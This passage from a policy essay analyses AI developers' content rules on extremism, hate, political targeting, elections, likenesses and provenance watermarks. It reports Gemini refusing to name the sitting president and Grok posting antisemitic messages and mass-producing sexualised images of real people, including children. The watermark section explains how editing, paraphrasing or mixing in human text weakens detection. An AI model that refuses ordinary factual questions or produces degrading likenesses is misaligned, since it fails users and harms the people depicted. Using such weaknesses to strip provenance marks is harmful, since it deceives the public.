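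OpenAI does keep one obvious topic rule, on erotica and gore. The model may produce such material only in suitable contexts, such as science, history, news or art. The rule restricts depiction but not discussion or opinions, so a user who asks whether it is all right to read erotica with his wife should get a plain yes.

### Extremism: a rule that depends on praise

OpenAI's clause on extremism prohibits the model from creating content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence". The model may discuss these agendas factually or critically in contexts such as news, history and education. For example, it can describe ISIS, but it should refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join, even with a disclaimer.

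The clause is viewpoint-based on its face. Under it, the model will write a critical essay about an organisation but refuse an admiring one of the same length. When he discussed posts about Al-Qaeda, Texas's solicitor general thought a platform should not be able to make this distinction.

The part of the rule that covers content that "aids" an armed group has a justification that does not depend on disapproval of the group's beliefs. Recruiting for the group and planning its attacks both help it to commit violence. The word "praises" is broader, because it also covers an essay that admires an organisation's discipline without asking anybody to join.

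OpenAI's examples suggest that it does not want to go that far. It labels a request to argue for Stalin as one in favour of "a violent extremist", yet it wants the model to comply. The sample answer lists achievements such as industrialisation while noting that the regime caused millions of deaths. This may be compatible with the ban on praise because Stalin is dead and has no organisation to recruit for, whereas ISIS can still use a pamphlet. If so, the clause should prohibit recruitment and practical support, and "praises" covers too much. As written, the clause gives a model little basis for deciding whether to argue for a living politician whom some people call an extremist and others support.

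### Hatred: a rule that names protected groups

The clause on hateful content forbids slurs, insults and any language that demeans people because of characteristics such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. A general clause on abuse covers everyone else, but users can switch it off. In OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse to write a roommate advertisement that excludes white people but should write one that excludes parents. It should also refuse to help taunt a boy at school for being gay, but it can write jokes about a professor's height and baldness if he asks for them.

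The ordinance in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* was similarly structured. It covered abuse based on race, colour, creed, religion or gender, but not abuse on other grounds. A legislature could not adopt OpenAI's clause either.

The clause protects white people and Christians as well as minorities. OpenAI's examples include a request for reasons to put Christians into camps, which the model should refuse. A user can check whether the model treats groups equally with paired prompts that change only the group. The clause does treat hostile statements about any group differently from friendly ones, which becomes political when people disagree about which statements are hostile. Many gay people find some religious teachings about homosexuality demeaning, while believers regard them as ordinary doctrine. The words "any language that demeans" do not settle that dispute, so the model has to take a position.

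Conversion therapy, the subject of *Chiles v. Salazar*, is an example. OpenAI wants the model to write a paragraph arguing that the practice is outdated and harmful, and comments that "Pseudo-Scientific practices can be critiqued", but it gives no example of a user asking for a defence. The model should generally write one under the clause on presenting any point of an opinion spectrum, as long as it does not demean gay or transgender people. But some readers would find any defence demeaning, and if the model agreed with them, it would write for only one side. The Court found that Colorado's law discriminated in much the same way.

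The human rights test permits rules against inciting ethnic hatred more readily, but it would still not support all of OpenAI's clause. An insult is not usually incitement, and the "etc." at the end of the list of protected groups makes it hard to know in advance whom the clause covers.

Other developers have been much vaguer. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, assesses several companies' policies on hate speech and misinformation, collected in January 2024, against international human rights law. It criticises them as too vague and too broad. AI21, an Israeli developer, listed hate speech among "illegal activities", alongside gambling and infringing intellectual property. That gives an American user almost no guidance, since the United States has no general legal category of hate speech. OpenAI's 2025 clause improves on this with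 a definition and worked examples, although most of the examples are easy.

### Political targeting: a form rule limited to a topic

OpenAI's rule on political manipulation forbids material "specifically designed to manipulate the political views" of particular people or demographic groups. It allows political persuasion for a broad audience. For example, the model should write a persuasive speech for a candidate but refuse to write a letter that uses a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

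The rule also limits what users can ask for themselves. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two who cares about AI policy and is leaning towards one candidate asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI reasons that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

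The restriction applies whichever party or cause the message supports, and it depends on whom the message is meant for and how it is tailored, so it has much in common with a form rule. But it covers only political views. The clause would not cover a letter that used the neighbour's insecurities to sell him a boat, although another rule might. Like the candidates-only draft, the clause takes no side but singles out a subject. OpenAI could make it neutral by extending it to all manipulation that exploits a particular person's weaknesses, but may not have done so because that would also restrict a great deal of ordinary advertising.

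The line between a broad audience and a group is unclear too. OpenAI's list of forbidden requests includes one about changing the minds of "Indian voters", an audience of hundreds of millions. Three of the five requests on the list are meant to turn people against a sitting government or mayor, and none is meant to win support for one. A model that learned from these examples might favor incumbents, even though the rule's wording does not.

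OpenAI's usage policy is stricter than its specification. According to a note in the October 2025 specification, the policy prohibits political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. So the model may write a stump speech that the customer is not allowed to use in a campaign. The specification has a form rule limited to politics, and the usage policy adds something much closer to a topic rule.

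OpenAI's *Usage Policies* also forbid using its services for threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation, whoever the target is. These restrictions are content-based, but they apply regardless of viewpoint and mostly follow categories that the law already treats as harmful.

### When the same words get different answers

Some of OpenAI's rules depend on the purpose that a user reveals, rather than on the content or form of the output. The model should answer a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but it should refuse the same calculation if the user says that he is building the bomb and wants to buy enough explosives. Similarly, the model should describe common shoplifting methods to a shopkeeper who wants to prevent theft, but should not give tips to a thief.

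This sort of rule is neutral about viewpoint only if the model reads intentions consistently. If it assumed that questions about protest tactics came from activists when they mentioned one cause and from rioters when they mentioned another, it would favour a side even though no rule required it to. OpenAI tries to limit this by telling the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. A root-level clause on fairness also requires it to apply the same standards to similar cases. In the clause's example, two students named Mike and Maria submit the same proof and must get the same score.

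Another exception covers material that the user supplies. The model may translate, summarise or classify such material even when it would not be allowed to write it. A content moderator, for example, may have to know what a hateful leaflet in another language means. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the leaflet, so a translation adds little risk. The model must not add to the material or make it more effective. When the user has not supplied the material, OpenAI treats forbidden content that the model writes backwards or in code as if the model had written it plainly.

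### Anthropic's judgment and its narrower political ban

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, emphasises character and judgment more than specific clauses, whereas OpenAI's specification consists mostly of rules of action. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's latest revision widened this difference. The constitution does have a short list of absolute prohibitions, none of which restricts ordinary political opinions. They cover matters such as mass-casualty weapons, sexual material involving children and helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power.

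For political questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and avoid volunteering opinions on divisive issues. It should be willing to make the best case for positions it does not hold, in terms their supporters would recognise. Business customers can adjust these defaults within Anthropic's limits.

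OpenAI and Anthropic handle the model's own opinions differently. In one of OpenAI's approved answers on affirmative action, the model begins by saying that it has no opinions on the subject. Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic's approach is more candid if training has given a model political leanings, but it can lead users to wonder what the undisclosed view is and whether it affects the answers.

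Anthropic's approach has the same kind of exception as OpenAI's. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people dislike it. Claude's reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. One of Anthropic's examples is the ethics of abortion, which helps by making clear that reticence covers one of the most disputed American issues. Many other issues mix values with evidence, so Claude has to separate the two within a single answer. For example, whether immigration lowers wages is an empirical question, but how much that should matter is a question of values.

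The clearest change has been in Anthropic's usage policy, which used to ban campaign and lobbying content broadly, including promoting a candidate, party or issue and asking for votes or donations. The ban took no side, but it was a topic rule because it excluded a large category of political advocacy. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a revision to take effect in September, explaining that the blanket approach had got in the way of legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. The revised policy concentrates on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters and campaigns.

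Anthropic moved from banning a kind of political content to banning certain methods. A council candidate who had Claude write a leaflet about potholes would have broken the old policy. The revised policy allows the leaflet but bars her from using voter data to produce a different version for each household.

The new policy is still not fully content-neutral, because voter targeting, like OpenAI's political targeting, is a method defined partly by its subject. "Disruptive" is also less precise than "deceptive". Giving people the wrong polling date is clearly disruptive, but a mass protest that delays a council vote also disrupts a democratic process, and many people would consider the protest part of democracy. If Anthropic interpreted the word according to whether it sympathised with the protesters, the rule would become viewpoint-based in practice.

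### Google's restriction on election questions

The best-known topic rule is Google's restriction on election questions. In December 2023, before a year of major elections, Google announced that it would restrict the election-related questions its chatbot, then called Bard, would answer. It extended the restriction to other countries in 2024. The chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, responded to many such questions by suggesting Google Search.

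Google described this as a precaution. Refusing every election question keeps a chatbot from giving out a wrong polling date, which can stop someone from voting, and avoids the accusation that it answers only one party's questions. But the restriction also covered questions with uncontroversial answers. In March 2025, four months after the American presidential election, TechCrunch found that Gemini was still refusing many political questions and had declined to identify the sitting president and vice-president.

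Under OpenAI's specification, a refusal like that would count as a failure. Google's restriction, like the election ban among the four drafts, is far broader than the danger it addresses. A narrower rule could have required Gemini to take voting dates and procedures from official sources but let it explain what a candidate proposed. That rule would still have been about elections, but it would have restricted much less.

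### xAI and Meta

xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. In July 2025 the instructions told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the line that month, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

The part of the instruction about evidence is neutral enough, but people mostly use "politically incorrect" for opinions that offend progressives. The phrase therefore works as a proxy for a set of viewpoints, much as "political sign" was a proxy for a subject in Gilbert, Arizona. An instruction not to avoid any well-substantiated claim, however unpopular, would have covered the same evidence without suggesting a political direction.

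Another of xAI's 2025 instructions let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and give a non-partisan one instead. OpenAI, by contrast, lets users ask for one side. xAI's rule makes it harder to obtain a slanted answer and post it as proof of the model's real opinion, but it also makes Grok less useful to people with legitimate reasons to want one side's case, such as a student preparing for a debate.

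Meta's rules for Llama 4, a family of models released for download in April 2025, include several restrictions that apply regardless of subject. Users may not impersonate someone without consent or legal right, pass off the model's output as written by a human, or generate fake reviews. A ban on harassment and bullying covers individuals and groups and is not limited to a list of protected characteristics, so it is broader than OpenAI's hate clause and less open to the objection in *R.A.V.* However, these rules are licence terms for models that anyone can download and run on a private computer. Meta cannot see the output there or close an account, so it may never learn of breaches.

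## Rules on impersonation and realistic likenesses

Meta's licence for Llama 4 bans impersonation in a few words, but a model has to answer several questions to apply such a ban to a particular request. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a town's mayor and asks for a video of her taking an envelope of cash from a builder. The model needs to determine whether she is a real person, whether she agreed, whether a reasonable viewer would think the video genuine, whether it will carry a label, and whether it is a parody. None of these questions depends on the video's message about bribery or local politics, so there is a good case that the rule is content-neutral. However, the model can observe only part of what it needs to answer each question.

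### Who is in the picture

Users usually indicate whom they want to depict by giving a name or uploading a photograph. OpenAI also uses a classifier to check whether an uploaded image contains a photorealistic person. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 99% of those that contained a photorealistic person, and about 90% of the images it flagged contained one. It recognised only 78% of the adults as adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. At launch the product would not edit photographs of children, so a young-looking adult might have been unable to edit her own picture.

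A classifier that detects photorealistic faces cannot tell whether the person exists. The face may be invented, or may resemble a real person by accident. Image models can often draw a famous person from a name alone, but they cannot recognise a user's neighbour. To change that, a developer would have to keep a database of ordinary people's faces, which would threaten privacy more than most fakes do. It is safest to assume that anyone in an uploaded photograph is real.

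Users can also describe a famous person without giving a name, so it helps to check the finished picture as well as the request. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test with prompts designed to break all kinds of company rules, not only those on likeness. Of 3,112 images, 685 broke a rule. The filter on requests would have caught 77% of these, the filter on images 87%, and the two together 96%.

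### Whether they agreed

A picture of someone doesn't show whether they consented to it. A request for a video of the mayor welcoming visitors looks exactly the same whether it comes from her press officer or a hoaxer. The same problem arises with organisations, because a model can recognise a bank's name and logo but cannot determine whether the user drafting a letter to the bank's customers works there.

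The easiest solution is to ask users to confirm that they have permission, which stops careless people but few dishonest ones. A model can also check requests against a list of people who have objected, but this protects only those who know the list exists. The most reliable method is to have people register their own face and voice and choose who may use them. Even then, permission for one use does not cover every other use, so someone who lets her friends put her in birthday videos has not agreed to appear in a casino advertisement.

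### Whether it looks genuine

Under its former policy on manipulated media, Meta considered whether a video would mislead an "average person". The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) describes how Meta looked for unnatural facial movements, odd pixelation and mouths out of sync with the sound, and read captions for disclaimers. Meta assumed that clear parodies and impossible scenes, such as a person surfing on the moon, would fool nobody.

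A model can assess most of these things in its own output, but visual flaws are becoming a poor guide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) warns that the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, as the company also said of the previous version. The plausibility of the scene therefore has to count for more.

The model must predict who will see its output and in what setting. A comedian's followers may recognise a clip as a joke, but the same clip may fool voters who receive it in a family group chat. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 Model Spec that when a business builds on the model, the model cannot detect whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. A cautious developer would judge a clip as if it will be shared without its caption, although this will block some harmless jokes.

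### Labels and parody

The model, or the product around it, can add a label, but there is no way to tell in advance whether someone will crop it off. If deception is the only danger, a label that stays on is usually enough for the model to make the clip.

Parody is harder to judge. The model can recognize exaggeration, and the user may say that the request is a joke, but a hoaxer would say the same. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that some deceptive content is "highly contextual" and hard for classifiers to detect.

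A simpler rule would treat parody as evidence about whether viewers would believe a clip, rather than as a separate excuse. A video of a mayor swimming in a vault of gold coins would need no label because nobody would believe it. A realistic bribery video would need one even if the user finds it funny. The model would not have to decide whether the satire is fair or any good. The rule would be worse for satirists who want to fool the audience for a few seconds before revealing the joke.

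### Why a cartoon passes

The same accusation can pass in one medium and fail in another:

| Request | Would people think it genuine? | Sensible result |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of the mayor taking a bribe | No, it is plainly a drawing | Make it |
| Speech in the mayor's style, headed as a parody | No | Make it |
| Email in the mayor's name telling staff to pay an invoice | Yes | Refuse unless the mayor's office is clearly asking |
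| Phone message in the mayor's cloned voice | Yes | Refuse without proof of consent |
| Photorealistic picture of the mayor surfing on the moon | No, it is impossible | Make it |
| Photorealistic video of the mayor taking a bribe | Yes | Refuse, or make it only with a label that stays on |

A cartoon can make the same rude accusation about a mayor as a realistic video. But people understand a cartoon as the artist's opinion, whereas a realistic video looks like evidence that something happened. A likeness rule restricts the false evidence without restricting the accusation itself. If the accusation is defamatory, the cartoon may still break a content-based rule.

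Text is the weakest evidence of who produced it, since anyone can type a name at the bottom of a letter. A rule against imitating a person's prose style would block a lot of harmless writing and prevent very little fraud. For text, the rule should depend on whether the message makes a false claim about who sent it. Voices are different because people use them to identify each other, especially on the phone. The Oversight Board noted that audio can also mislead more than video because it contains fewer clues that it is fake.

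OpenAI avoided most of these judgments in GPT-4o's voice feature. According to ConductAtlas, the company restricted the model to a preset list of approved voices and used a classifier to check the audio as the model produced it. The classifier only has to compare the output with the approved voice, which is much easier than judging consent or parody. But such a rule also prevents a user who is losing his voice to illness from having the model speak in his old voice.

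### OpenAI's changing line

OpenAI tried to block every picture of a public figure in its DALL·E image models. When it released image generation in GPT-4o on 25 March 2025, it began to allow pictures of adult public figures, under the same restrictions as edited photographs of anybody else. It still tried to block erotic and hateful images, for example, and photorealistic images of public figures under 18. Public figures could opt out. OpenAI said the change would help educational, historical, satirical and political speech.

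Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the company's reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that OpenAI wanted the same policy for everyone, whatever their status, and did not want to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment. The DALL·E block had treated political parties equally, but it had kept users from depicting the people political satire is usually about.

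For video, OpenAI chose the opposite default. When Sora 2 launched on 30 September 2025, it did not support generating public figures from text, and it blocked videos of any real person who had not opted in. People opted in through a feature called "cameo", later renamed "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that a likeness includes the voice as well as the face. People could choose who used their likeness, withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete every video that featured them, including other users' drafts. OpenAI said it made these policies stricter than those for images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and sound.

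Users of the first, invitation-only release generated likenesses of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. On 20 October 2025, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, talent agencies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, in which it expressed regret and said it had strengthened its protections (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The written rule had required consent from the start, so the failure was in enforcement.

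OpenAI's rule itself left a gap for dead people, since it allowed users to depict dead celebrities. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, describes how users flooded Sora with videos of historical figures doing things they would never have done. Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter, Bernice King, complained that users were treating her father's image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way. OpenAI paused depictions of him in mid-October. According to CP24 (2025), the company also let the representatives of other dead public figures opt out, while acknowledging "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures.

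On 23 March 2026 OpenAI loosened its rule for living people, letting users make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI had no obvious way to verify consent, so it set even stricter limits on what these videos could show than it did for registered characters. It also watermarked every such video that a user shared. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April, which left little evidence of how well the new rule worked.

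### Grok and the undressing requests

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could post a photograph of a real person and, with a short prompt, have Grok alter it to show that person undressed. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that some of the people in these images were children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 of these were of children. That figure is less certain than the total because it rests on only about 100 images in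 the sample. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not see the original photographs or the requests and did not determine who had consented, so some of the images may show invented people or consenting adults. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million were of real people who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images.

X first limited the image feature to paying users, on 8 and 9 January 2026. This reduced the number of people who could make such images without changing what the remaining users could make. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", in a statement quoted by DW. This restriction applied to all users, including subscribers. Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports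 that the company also said it would block such content in places where it was illegal. California had announced an investigation the same day.

These measures left gaps. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in images after the change on X. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its own Grok investigation in October.

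The January restriction was also oddly written, because it depended on clothing and did not mention consent. A swimwear shop could not use Grok to edit a picture of a model who had signed a contract, but a user could still ask for a degrading picture of a fully dressed colleague. Vergnolle writes that some of the images showed children coming to physical harm, which a rule about bikinis does not address either. Requiring consent for any realistic edit of a real person would have dealt with all these cases, though X would have needed a way to check that consent.

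### Judging the harm instead of the method

The Oversight Board made the main objection to this kind of rule in February 2024, in a case about an altered video of President Biden with his adult granddaughter that a user had posted on Facebook. The original footage showed him placing an "I Voted" sticker above her chest. The altered seven-second clip looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be groping her, and the caption called him a "sick pedophile". Meta's manipulated media policy covered only videos that were made or altered with AI and showed people saying words they had not said. Meta left the clip up because it was edited without AI and showed an action rather than speech.

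The Board agreed that the clip did not break the policy, but it found the policy incoherent and "inappropriately focused on how content has been created". Experts it consulted broadly agreed that video edits made without AI, which most phones can do, are not necessarily less misleading than AI-made content. The Board saw little sense in covering words but not actions, or video but not audio. It also wrote that misleading people is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression under human rights law. It therefore recommended that Meta state which harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with the right to vote, and that Meta label altered media and leave it up if it broke no other rule.

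In *Altered Video of President Biden*, updated in April 2024, Meta accepted all three of the Board's recommendations. It planned to start labelling a wider range of material as "Made with AI" in May and to stop removing videos solely under the old policy in July. It had surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82% favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they did not say.

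Meta overstated its compliance when it said it had implemented the recommendations in full. The "Made with AI" label still depended on how the media was made, since Meta applied it when it detected technical signs of AI or when the person posting disclosed its use. The looped Biden clip would not have qualified. Meta also provided for a more prominent label on any digitally created or altered media, but only if it posed a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. That label covers edits made without AI, but Meta has to decide which matters are important.

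The Board's criticism is convincing against a rule that depends on which tool somebody used, but much weaker against one that depends on whether the result passes for a genuine recording. The Board wrote that judging whether media is authentic carries less risk of bias against particular viewpoints than judging whether a message is true. Its proposed remedy, a label on significantly altered media, is also a rule about form.

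A model also has less information about harm than a platform does. Facebook could see the clip's caption and knew that it had about 30 views, but a model makes a clip before anyone has posted it. The choice of tool matters less at this stage, because everything the model generates is AI-made. But an assistant that can operate video-editing software could produce the Biden loop without generating new images, so the rule should also cover edits.

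A rule based on form alone is too crude, however, because it treats a realistic video for a grandfather's birthday the same as a bribery hoax released the night before an election. A developer could use form to decide which outputs need a label, and likely harm to decide which ones to refuse. This would answer most of the Board's objection while limiting how often the model has to predict harm.

### Whether realism makes fakes more effective

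The case for singling out realistic fakes is weaker if they are no more convincing than text. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this on 5,750 Americans in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). They presented invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, an audio recording or a text headline. Up to half of the participants found the deepfakes credible, but the video was no more credible than the same story in audio or text.

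An earlier study, *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021), did find an advantage for video. It showed 7,609 Americans political messages either as videos or as detailed transcripts. People were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video. The effect on their attitudes was much smaller, and the gap between video and text was no larger than the gap between text and seeing nothing. The two studies may differ on belief because a headline reads like a news report, while a transcript reads like an unsupported claim.

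Video and sound can also help people spot a fake. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh et al., 2024) found, in five experiments with 2,215 participants, that people told real speeches from fabricated ones more accurately with video and sound than with a transcript alone. That advantage will probably shrink as fakes improve. The paper also found that deepfakes with good synthetic voices were harder to detect than those with voice actors.

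Voice cloning has the clearest evidence of danger. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results give little support to the idea that realistic video is especially effective at changing political opinions. They give more support to rules against false evidence of who is speaking or what happened, particularly in audio. The danger may be greater now than these results suggest, since Barari and colleagues ran their experiments in 2020 and video models are now far better.

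Some critics think the fear was misplaced from the start. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt in August 2026, called it "largely overhyped" and argued that the more common problem is people blaming deepfakes when a genuine video shows them behaving badly. That may be right about political deception, but it does not apply to the Grok images, which could humiliate the people in them even though everyone knew they were fake.

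### Where the rule stops being neutral

A rule that protects only officials or candidates has the same weakness as the candidates-only draft, because it gives special protection to the people citizens most need to criticise. Protecting everyone avoids this problem, but an opt-out can reintroduce it. If one party's leader joins OpenAI's opt-out list and the other party's leader does not, the model will draw satirical pictures of only the second. It would then fail a paired-prompt test, even though OpenAI had applied the same rule to both. A developer could reduce this unevenness by letting politicians opt out of realistic images but not cartoons.

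The pause on depictions of King shows another way content can influence a rule. The pause was neutral, since it stopped admiring videos as well as insulting ones. But OpenAI introduced it because of "disrespectful depictions", and a historical figure with no estate to object may get no such protection. If families can remove a dead politician from a video tool whenever they dislike what people make, the favourable portrayals in authorised films will face less competition.

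Applying an exception for satire requires judging what a work means, and reasonable people disagree about that. Most members of the Oversight Board thought viewers could easily see that the Biden clip had been edited to loop, but a minority thought it could still mislead an average user. A model that decided such cases by whether it judged the joke fair would be discriminating by viewpoint, however its rule was worded. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 lists "religious satire" among the categories that its safeguards should protect against, next to fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. The card does not explain which satire it means, but the phrase describes a subject and an attitude towards it. An obvious cartoon of a religious leader would deceive nobody, so a rule on realistic likenesses could not justify refusing it.

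A developer has good reason to give up content neutrality for sexual images. If a woman's colleagues are passing round a realistic nude picture of her, labelling it as fake does not help her, because the picture harms her even if nobody believes it is real. Content matters because the same picture with her clothes on might be harmless, and form matters because a written insult or a crude drawing does not expose her body in the same way. Consent can make such a picture an adult's own choice rather than abuse, but it makes no difference if the picture shows a child.

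OpenAI built this combination into Sora 2, with extra filters against nudity wherever a real person appeared. In its tests with adversarial prompts, the filters stopped 98.4% of sexual content that used a real person's likeness and 96% of other sexual content. The European Union's ban on nudification tools, which took effect in early December 2026, also targets one kind of content. Such rules are content-based but viewpoint-neutral, and a developer can apply them equally to a senator, her opponent and a private citizen.

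## Rules on marking where content came from

A label can make a realistic video of a mayor taking a bribe acceptable, but only if the label stays attached to the video. Developers have three main ways to mark content, and each fails in different circumstances.

| Technique | What the developer adds | Who can check it | How ordinary use removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Words or an icon on or beside the content | Anyone who sees it | Cropping, or copying text without the label |
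| Signed metadata | A signed record inside the file | Anyone with compatible software | Screenshots, re-saving, changing the file format |
| Statistical watermark | A hidden pattern in the words, pixels or sound | Anyone with the key or access to a detector | Heavy editing, paraphrasing, quoting a short excerpt |

A visible label needs no special software, but nothing ties it to the content's actual source. For example, a politician filmed taking cash could post the genuine footage with an "AI-generated" label to make people think it is fake.

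Signed metadata is harder to fake. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), both camera manufacturers and AI developers use it. When Claude creates an image file, Anthropic attaches a small record stating that Claude made or processed it. Under the standard, the record contains a digital fingerprint of the file, and the company signs the record with a private key. Other software can then confirm that the company issued the record and that nobody has altered the file since.

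However, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a screenshot or a change of format can strip the record, so a missing record proves very little. A valid record shows only where a file came from. For example, a camera could sign an authentic photograph of a staged scene.

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID is a family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. In images, it changes pixels too slightly for people to notice. The pattern can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata, which is a good reason to use both watermarks and metadata. OpenAI does so for supported images, according to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026).

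### A text watermark step by step

Plain text has no pixels to adjust, so the pattern has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In 2023 researchers at the University of Maryland published a scheme that changes how the software picks:

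1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into favoured tokens and others. The split looks random and changes from one position to the next.
2. The software makes the favoured tokens somewhat more likely, then picks one as usual.
3. A detector with the same key later reconstructs each split and counts how many of the text's tokens were favoured.

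Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", an example Anthropic uses, and "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely to come next. If the key favours "grey", the software will pick it more often than "overcast". The key might favour "overcast" after a different word, so a reader would not notice either word appearing unusually often.

People who write without the key use favoured tokens only by chance. The detector therefore measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

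z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of favoured tokens, and γ (gamma) is the share of favoured tokens expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured tokens over the number expected, and the bottom is the standard deviation, or how much the count typically varies by chance.

A 200-token text with γ = 0.5 would contain about 100 favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. If the detector finds 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.24. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

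Short text has too few tokens for reliable detection. If 65% of tokens are still favoured but the text has only 20 tokens, g is 13 and z is only 1.34. About 13% of unmarked texts of that length would have at least 13 favoured tokens.

Predictable text is hard to mark because the model has few choices. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", whether or not the watermark favours it. Suppose 100 of the 200 tokens are forced like this and only 50% of them are favoured, while the other 100 are still favoured 65% of the time. The number of favoured tokens falls to 115 and z falls to 2.12. The detector would need 800 tokens of such text to bring z back to 4.24. Computer code has the same problem, since changing a term may break the program.

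Mixing marked and unmarked text also weakens the signal. If a student pastes the original 200 marked tokens into an essay that totals 1,000 tokens, the expected score for the whole essay is only about 1.9. If the university lowered its threshold to 2 to catch her, it would wrongly flag about 23,000 of every million unmarked essays, compared with about 30 at a threshold of 4.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. It leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and only replaces the random number that selects the next word with one calculated from the key and the last few words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knew the digits could recognise the game afterwards. Some early press accounts, such as *Claude watermark marks more than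 the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026), wrongly described the watermark as a favoured-word scheme. Its detector uses a different calculation from the one described earlier, but short and predictable texts are still hard to mark.

### The European and Californian laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The people or organisations that use these systems, whom the Act calls deployers, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in *EU AI Act* (2026).

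The provider's duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers both.

The exceptions are wide. According to Stan, providers need not mark output when a system only helps with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Deployers need not label an AI-written novel or marketing copy. They can also publish an AI-written news article without a label if a human reviews it and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility.

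The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a recognised, voluntary way to show that they comply with their mandatory duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign as providers agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

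California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later moved its starting date to 2 August 2026. It applies to developers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden mark that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation, as far as technically feasible. They must also provide a free detection tool and give users the option of adding a visible label, which some deployers in Europe are required to add.

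### Claude's watermark and its users

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text worldwide. It has since extended the watermark to many older models. The mark does not identify the user or the conversation, and a detector can show only that Claude was probably involved.

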